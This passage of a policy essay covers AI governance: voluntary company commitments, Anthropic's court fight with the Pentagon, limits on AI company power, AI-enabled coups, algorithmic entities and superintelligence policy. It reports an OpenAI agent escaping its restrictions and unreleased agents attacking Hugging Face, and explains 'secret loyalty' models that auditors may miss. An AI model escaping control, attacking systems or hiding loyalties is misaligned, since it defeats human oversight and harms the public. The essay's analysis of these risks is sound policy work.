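Earlier promises give some idea of what to expect. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but the public can't verify undisclosed work.

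### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

A leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In its first decade, the programme had no outside audits, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

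*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, after adjusting for differences such as size and type of business. One explanation is that the programme attracted polluters that were more interested in sharing the good reputation of its cleaner members than in meeting its standards.

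Later research is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that plants in the programme polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside it, but their separate study found that it reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts news coverage, whereas steady pollution does neither. If AI is similar, voluntary programmes should do more to prevent failures that embarrass the developer than harms to other people that build up quietly, such as higher rents.

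Nuclear operators had a stronger programme. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they feared that one more accident anywhere could close every reactor. The institute sends experienced operators to inspect each plant and grades it. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives see one another's at a yearly meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s, though stricter government rules also contributed.

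Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of the institute, that it relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants. The institute had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

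AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's disaster could lead to regulation of all of them. But most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they could tell one another about their mistakes without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and if one frankly reported a failed safeguard, the other could use the report to win business. They also have no American regulator that can halt a model.

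### Promises by Google and Anthropic

Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. In February 2025 it removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but doesn't rule out weapons.

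Anthropic's most important promise, made in a policy first published in September 2023, was to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

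A reasonable defence of this change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may end up with the same model and worse safeguards. But the new promise protects the public least during a race, because competitors are likely to be close behind, and that is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The defence is a better argument for a rule that binds every developer than for this change.

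Company restraint has some value. OpenAI stopped work with its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its restrictions, though no American law required it to. Such decisions help most when a company learns of a danger before officials do, but the company can reverse them by itself. California requires a large developer that materially changes its safety plan to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes any weakening of the plan public but doesn't prevent it.

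### Anthropic's refusal

On the day its weaker pause policy took effect, Anthropic met with Hegseth and defended two other limits, which barred the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a Pentagon agreement of July 2025 was worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

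In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

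The Pentagon's distrust grew after an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

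At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger, while the second treats it as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation is dated 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

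OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The contract language it published allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. It also bars using them to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, the clause adds little to the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard a few days earlier.

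### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
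| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in contract negotiations. The Pentagon had first claimed that the company might disable Claude during a war. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as required, why milder measures would not work.

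In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, and that section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but it noted that Claude had refused government requests, and it worried that a model might shut down during an operation.

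The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. Lin found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security agencies, in the incident the government cited most, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The two disputed limits were also contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes.

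The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, although the older law already offered a narrower model. The best argument against the majority is that its reading covers so much, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review adds that a software company could qualify merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects to the uncertainty this breadth creates for contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind pointed the other way.

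The Washington majority disagreed with Lin on the constitutional claims, though not on the statutes. It nevertheless said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and should have given it a hearing first. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, and that a chance to respond afterwards was enough. The rulings may differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order.

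The practical result favours the Pentagon, which may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, although the Washington ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will agree to rehear it, given that it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

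### Who should set limits on military AI?

Not all free-market groups sided with the Pentagon. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic. Opponents of state interference in business have reason to object when the government punishes a company over its terms of sale.

Anthropic's supporters can argue that a developer knows best how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about military expertise. Manufacturers routinely state what their products can't safely do. A company can also act before legislators notice a problem, and in a free market it may decline a sale.

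The Pentagon answers that voters didn't choose Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting gives the accusation some support. Anthropic's leaders reportedly said there that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit, but there would be no time to wait for such a call while a missile was approaching. Another company might also choose worse limits, for example by refusing to support an ally its owner disliked.

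The president and the defence secretary are accountable for military operations, can see secret intelligence and can change their instructions quickly. But if they alone set the limits, "all lawful uses" gives little protection where the law sets no rules. The executive's own lawyers also give the first and often the only opinion on what is lawful.

Congress moves slowly and knows little about any particular model, but a statute would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers. The military could not then escape a limit by changing vendors, as it did when OpenAI replaced Anthropic. Legislators would also have to defend their choice in public. The Senate's proposed defence bill partly addresses autonomous weapons, but someone still has to decide how far the government may use AI to watch its own citizens.

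Anthropic's two limits should be settled in different ways. The first is largely a technical question of whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets. The company can warn that it isn't, and the Pentagon can test the model and buy another if it disagrees. Congress should decide whether the government may analyse the movements and purchases of millions of Americans, because that is a question about rights, on which an AI developer has no special authority. A company may still reasonably refuse to help until Congress decides.

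This would leave the Pentagon free to end a contract and Anthropic free to refuse one. The March injunction (Lin, 2026) likewise left the Pentagon free to switch AI suppliers. The government's best reply is that cancelling its own contract would not have removed Claude from the systems of contractors and their suppliers. That justifies a rule about which software contractors may use in military work, but not Hegseth's February threat against companies that buy Claude for unrelated business.

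## The case for limiting the power of AI companies

Fines and audits restrain a company only if the government is able and willing to impose them. Some researchers think an AI developer could become rich enough to shape its own regulation, and that its AI could become too capable for outsiders to check. They therefore favor limiting how much power a company can acquire, even if it has broken no law.

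### How a company could outgrow its regulators

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a few people could take over a country with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Much of their reasoning also applies to a company that merely wants to escape regulation:

1. A company's leaders need many people to carry out their plans, and any of those people can refuse, resign or talk to the press.
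2. AI could do those people's work, and the leaders could train it to obey only them.
3. A company can use its best models before outsiders see them, so its leaders could have better strategic advice and hacking tools than the officials who supervise them.
4. Selling AI brings in money, which the company can spend on lobbying and elections to weaken the rules.
5. Therefore penalties and inspections could fail against the most powerful companies.

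When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees used their power to help him, but they could have used it against him. If AI did their work, that power would pass to whoever controlled the AI.

Leaders could also hide what they had done. A chief executive could have the company's AI researchers build a next model that secretly serves him, and that model could build the same loyalty into its successors, one of which the army eventually buys. Davidson and his co-authors call this "secret loyalty" and cite an experiment that suggests auditors might miss it. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could see the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

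The third step concerns internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company could automate its own research this way and accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. Testing before release would come too late to prevent this. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

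### Which steps have evidence behind them

The strongest evidence concerns internal deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included models that OpenAI had not released. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July. A model can therefore do harm before its release, and outsiders may not hear about it until weeks later. But OpenAI had lost control of its agents, which is different from an executive using them to gain power.

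Subordinates have sometimes restrained their leaders by refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. But refusal doesn't always work. In October 1973, two senior American officials resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and a third then fired him.

The claims about future AI are much more speculative. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system. They divide the company's projected computing power, 10²³ operations per second, by estimates of what a human brain uses, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. They assume that AI will be as efficient as a brain, and their highest estimate is 10,000 times their lowest.

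They also expect fewer companies to compete at the frontier as costs rise, but the data they cite show an increase. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since.

The AI industry now funds political groups. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. A developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $100 million in about 29 hours. The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that favors more safety rules, so the industry's money doesn't all support the same side.

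The money's effect on legislation is less clear. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies and found that in roughly three cases out of four, contributions had either no significant effect on legislators' votes or the opposite of the expected effect. Those studies predate today's unlimited spending groups, and they could not detect cases where legislators decided against introducing a bill for fear of such a group.

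The best argument for acting on this incomplete evidence is that a company could block attempts to limit its power once it has too much. This supports taking modest precautions now more than it supports breaking companies up.

### Merger control and break-up

In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can ask a court to stop a merger that may substantially lessen competition. To break up an existing company, they generally have to prove that it gained or kept a monopoly by illegal means, because size alone is not an offence. A company's political power is not part of either test.

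Recent decisions show how hard these tests are to meet:

- **Google.** A federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He did require it to share some search data with competitors, and barred exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini AI app.
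- **Meta.** In November 2025 another judge, James Boasberg, rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He found that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI.** Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review their partnership as a merger. Microsoft had invested billions and had influence over OpenAI, but had not gained control of it.

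The Google and Meta cases each took almost five years, and ChatGPT appeared while both were under way. A break-up that takes that long would come too late to restrain a company whose advantage grows within months. Merger control is more useful because it applies before companies combine, but the Microsoft decision shows that a large investment can fall outside it. Legislators could close that gap by requiring review whenever a large technology company buys a substantial stake in a frontier developer or gets exclusive access to its models.

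Davidson and colleagues would also separate stages of the AI business by encouraging independent companies that adapt and sell access to models, and by discouraging developers from designing their own chips. This could raise costs, since companies often combine these stages to save money.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to object. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". California supervises charitable assets held in the state, and The Markup (2025) reported that the state's lawyers reminded OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated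 to its charitable purpose".

Both accepted a revised plan in October 2025, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose it in court. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the nonprofit's control. The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) sets these main terms:

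- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and not the shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of mission.
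- A San Francisco court decides disputes over the agreement.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. The rule on safety decisions is the most unusual, because shareholders could sue the directors of an ordinary company for ignoring profit.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This overstates the case a little, since the nonprofit's board did fire Altman in 2023, though it couldn't prevent his return. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has since testified that the committee formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance. He did not say which models, or why.

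The strongest reason for doubt is that almost all of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. The coalition Not For Private Gain reported that Kolter was the only exception as of September 2026. OpenAI had until late October to add a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to oversee the company. The nonprofit also owned a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value would reduce the nonprofit's funds for charity.

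The agreement also has gaps. It lets the safety committee halt a "release", but a company could use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. The committee can also require other precautions, which might cover internal use, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". And the nonprofit's board can give up its controlling shares. California would get notice, but the agreement doesn't expressly give it a veto.

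Developers that began as ordinary businesses, such as Google and Meta, have no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, so imposing similar terms on them would take a new statute. The statute should at least require a safety board that shares no members with the company's board, has its own staff, and has the power to stop the company from using a model internally.

### Public or shared control of the most capable systems

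A government could go further and run frontier development itself, as the United States did with nuclear weapons during the Second World War. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AI. A public project would put the most capable systems under the control of elected officials, but it would also leave the country with one supplier and nobody outside the project with enough expertise to check its work.

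Davidson and colleagues therefore prefer to avoid a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government does create one, they want the legislature to approve its senior appointments and several companies to be allowed to adapt and sell its models. They cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States, Britain and Canada managed nuclear research through a joint committee.

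Shared access is a more modest alternative. Companies would keep their models but let others use the most capable ones, with different rules for different abilities. Defenders of critical systems would get hacking tools first, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Companies would share strategic advice widely, including with every major political party. They would restrict access to weapons design, and several public bodies would supervise its use. However, every additional user might leak or misuse the model, which matters much more for weapons design than for political strategy.

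### Duties to report internal use

California requires regular summaries of internal risks, and Illinois will too. These summaries are a start, but they do not have to reveal what a model can do or who is using it.

A better report would cover the points Davidson and colleagues list: the model's abilities, who is using it, for what and with how much computing power, what the developer trained it to do, and which safeguards apply. Legislators from all major parties and outside auditors would see the sensitive parts, so a president and a chief executive could not keep them to themselves. An inspector could check some of the report against the company's computing records. If a company reported that it was only testing a model, but the records showed the model using a third of the company's chips, the inspector would know to ask more.

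AI companies' internal use of their models also needs binding rules. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers models used internally. But Not For Private Gain notes that in May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document to comply with California and EU rules, and that this document mostly covers models released outside the company. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the narrower document, so OpenAI would face smaller penalties for breaking the stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework.

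### Limits on political spending

Federal law bans companies from giving money to candidates for federal office. But in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what companies spend on elections independently of a candidate. Congress therefore can't cap this spending unless the Court overrules that decision or the states ratify a constitutional amendment.

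Two narrower measures are more realistic. Congress could require political groups that now conceal their donors to name them, since eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements in the same case. It could also strengthen the existing ban on political contributions by federal contractors, which include many AI developers. The Federal Election Commission has let a parent company contribute even though its subsidiary held the contracts, and Congress could end that exception. Neither measure would keep AI wealth out of politics, because executives could still give their own money, as Brockman did.

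### Companies with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law may already allow a company with no people in it. He relied on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a private operating agreement. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, sets out Bayern's steps:

1. One person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
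2. The operating agreement provides that the LLC will do whatever a piece of software determines.
3. The person withdraws, leaving the software in charge.

The software would control a legal person, the LLC, without being one itself. It could use the LLC to own property, sign contracts and hire people. Bayern's example was a program that runs Bitcoin vending machines.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism. Unlike a human criminal, the software would risk only the company's money, not prison. It could also form new companies in other jurisdictions, in as little as an hour and for as little as $70, so closing one would achieve little. Vicarious liability would be a weak deterrent, because no owner would lose anything when the company paid.

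Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, worries more about wealth and politics. He calculates that $1 million invested for 150 years at past rates of return would grow to $1.6 trillion, which an immortal company could spend on politicians. That is a return of about 10% a year before inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the sum would be worth about $19 billion in today's money, a large fortune but smaller than many personal fortunes today. He also writes that *Citizens United* permits unrestricted corporate donations to politicians, but the ruling covers only independent spending.

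Bayern's argument faces several objections. Many states base their laws on the uniform LLC act, under which a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override this rule, or that two LLCs could become each other's only member. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept a reading that legislators never intended. An operating agreement is also an agreement among members, so it would be odd to enforce one for a company that has no members. American banks must identify a person who controls any company that opens an account. The software could use cryptocurrency to avoid banks, but not to avoid most landlords or suppliers. No court appears to have ruled on Bayern's argument.

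A short statute could settle it with four rules:

- Every company must have a named adult with the legal power and the practical means to stop its software, and no operating agreement may waive this.
- Every chain of ownership must end with people or a public body, so that two companies can't simply own each other. (Charities would need a separate rule based on their directors.)
- If the position stays empty for 30 days, a court appoints someone to take over the assets and switch the software off.
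- Whoever set up the company remains liable for what it does until another person takes over.

LoPucki doubted that any one state could enforce such rules, because states compete for registration fees and a company can easily move to another state. Yampolskiy also doubts that such a major reform would pass in so many jurisdictions. Congress could avoid this problem by applying the statute to any company that does business in the United States. In 2021 it passed a law that made most small companies report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. Restoring that duty would help officials find companies that no person owns or controls. A dishonest founder could still pay someone to sign the form, so the person named on it should be liable for failing to supervise the software.

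### The danger of more competitors or a stronger state

Breaking up developers could make AI more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team could move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the danger could increase if there were more teams or if teams knew more about one another's progress. The model is simple and assumes that the first team to succeed gains an enormous advantage. But the finding about shared knowledge is a reason to send reports on companies' internal use of AI to officials and auditors instead of publishing everything.

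Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup counts against a single AI project, though they accept that one could reduce racing and better protect models from theft. Rules that bind every developer, such as mandatory tests, could slow a race without putting one organization in charge.

Transferring power from companies to the state is also dangerous, because the state commands the army. A president who controlled both the best AI and a large force of autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to agree to an illegal order. Independent companies can check governments, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon's response shows how weak that check can be.

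Davidson and colleagues suggest rules for military AI that address this danger. Different officers would command separate groups of weapons, and several people would have to approve any large operation. The army would buy from several suppliers whose weapons ran on different developers' AI, and people could shut the weapons down with a switch that did not depend on that AI. Davidson and colleagues more tentatively suggest forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

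These rules would make a coup harder, but they have military disadvantages. Extra approvals take time, and an enemy might learn to trigger the shutdown switch. The ban on firing at citizens has the smallest disadvantage, since an army seldom has a lawful reason to use autonomous weapons against its own population. Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the text agreed in Geneva includes such a ban.

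## Do these policies help with superintelligence?

A rule against firing on a country's own citizens might stop an ambitious president from using autonomous weapons to seize power. It would do less against an AI that nobody could control, because the AI might remove the rule.

People who worry about superintelligence disagree about how much today's policies on weapons and companies would help. Some see them as groundwork, and others think they waste trust that will be needed for a bigger problem. People who consider superintelligence a distraction think present harms are enough to justify the policies. A growing movement believes only a halt or an agreed slowdown would be enough.

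### Earlier proposals

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up research on the most dangerous new technologies, including intelligent robots. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, replied that countries would never accept a ban on technologies with so many peaceful uses. He instead wanted international agencies with the power to inspect and enforce. His main precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets countries run nuclear reactors while checking that they aren't making bombs. He conceded that the United States and Russia had never accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their own nuclear sites.

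In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) thought that heavy regulation would fail too. He argued that AI gives armies an advantage and individuals can research it privately, so restrictions would end up "empowering the worst nations on earth". He wanted the US government to fund research into AI that doesn't endanger people.

Part of his argument has weakened since 2010, because training the most capable models now takes large data centres full of advanced chips. Governments can find these data centres, and few individuals can afford them. But rivalry between states is as strong as ever.

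*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, separates proposals for society, such as regulating or banning research, from proposals to confine an AI or design it to be safe. Treaties and company law can't make a superintelligent system safe, but they can give researchers more time for the technical work or force developers to use its results.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn asked which direction policy should move from its current state, instead of describing an ideal system. One of their aims was for the world to be able to suppress a dangerous technology everywhere if necessary. By this standard, a policy can be useful now if it makes it easier to halt such a technology later.

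### Practice for a harder treaty

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind *Slaughterbots*, treats autonomous weapons as a trial run for more powerful AI. Treaties on autonomous weapons and on superintelligence would both require rival powers to limit a valuable technology that they keep secret and don't fully understand. Diplomats could learn from the smaller problem of autonomous weapons how to define what they are forbidding and how to bring armies into the talks. They get little practice elsewhere, because most international bodies that set principles for AI leave out military uses.

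Supporters also used to argue that weapons were the easiest place to start, since the public disliked them and few companies depended on them. That was reasonable in 2020, but the Pentagon has since sought a huge budget for autonomous warfare, and both armies in Ukraine rely on partly autonomous drones. If weapons are still the easiest case, the results are discouraging, because after 13 years of campaigning states have not even decided whether the rules should be binding.

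The technical skills don't carry over well either, because inspecting a drone's software has little in common with monitoring data centres.

Company duties are better groundwork for regulating superintelligence than weapons rules are. The developers that now report incidents to European and Californian officials are among those most likely to build superintelligence, if anyone does. Officials who already receive summaries of developers' internal use of their models could also ask how much of the next model is being designed by AI. Legislators could extend the European Commission's power over a model's sale to cover its training. Extending an existing regulator's powers would be much easier than creating a new regulator during an emergency.

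### Fewer weapons to seize

Limits on autonomous weapons might also leave fewer machines for a hostile AI to take over. Kyle Bogosian, a former artillery soldier who opposes a ban, doubts that this matters. In an online post written after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts called for a ban in 2017, he argued that a superintelligent AI could instead hack other systems, manipulate people or build its own robots.

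He is probably right. A ban on autonomous targeting would also leave armies with millions of piloted drones, for which a hostile AI could write targeting software. A cap on the number of armed drones would help more, as would a shutdown switch that works without software.

The argument is stronger against a human usurper, who can't build an army from nothing. A reader of Bogosian's post described a president who loses an election but keeps the codes that command the weapons. If human guards tried to remove him, his robot army would force them out. Bogosian answered that machines able to lead large formations would need general intelligence like a person's, so people could demand that they have "a decent moral compass". But the usurper might choose the machines' values. Another reader pointed out that many machines without general intelligence could do an army's work together.

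### The cost in trust and attention

*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* considers the complaint that the film *Slaughterbots* drew attention away from AI that improves itself without limit. It concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but lists conditions that could make them a global catastrophe: drones cost less than a dollar each, defences fall behind, armies adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, and general AI arrives late compared with progress in narrower AI and manufacturing. Because of the last condition, people have less reason to prioritise autonomous weapons the sooner they expect superintelligence.

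A more serious complaint is that weapons campaigns may alienate the armed forces. Any limit on superintelligence would need their help, because they run many of the satellites and intelligence services that would look for secret projects. Military officials who have spent years being told their weapons are immoral may not want to cooperate. Public pressure also works mainly in democracies. A protest like the one at Google over Project Maven is hard to imagine at a Russian arms manufacturer. If a campaign slows only Western armies, they have reason to distrust the same campaigners' next proposal.

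Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives this complaint some support. Seven months after the company refused the military's terms, its chief executive was calling for AI development to slow down, which would be hard without the government's help. But Trump has opposed restrictions on AI in general, so the dispute probably made little difference.

Talks on autonomous weapons divert little attention from superintelligence. The CCW's expert group met for ten days a year, and the disarmament diplomats who attended would otherwise mostly have worked on other weapons. The greater risk is that a failed treaty could damage trust. If states agreed that a person must approve every strike, and armies complied by having someone sign off without reviewing it, governments might conclude that all AI treaties are for show.

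Bogosian would rather work with armed forces than oppose them. He argued that safety requirements are strictest for machines designed to kill, so military projects could produce tests that other industries adopt. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the Pentagon's AI projects, which is evidence against his argument.

### Present harms as reason enough

People can support limits on autonomous weapons without believing in superintelligence. *Position: AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that the danger from these weapons "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development". It mainly warns that leaders may start more wars if replacing soldiers with machines means fewer of their own people die.

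Some researchers go further and call superintelligence a distraction. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticized an open letter that asked for a pause in AI development because they thought it focused on imaginary dangers and ignored what companies were already doing to people.

The best argument for their view is that researchers can measure present harms and test remedies, as they did with German petrol prices and pollution audits in Gujarat, but can't test rules on a machine that doesn't exist. Policies aimed at superintelligence may also do harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting who may develop advanced AI would concentrate power in a few hands.

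This position supports most of the policies on weapons and corporate misconduct, so people who disagree about superintelligence can often vote for the same bill. But people who hold it can miss dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. A regulator who looked only at products on sale would have had no reason to ask about OpenAI's unreleased models until they attacked Hugging Face. That attack was a present harm, and it justifies rules on how companies use their models internally, even for someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy.

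### Calls for a halt or a slowdown

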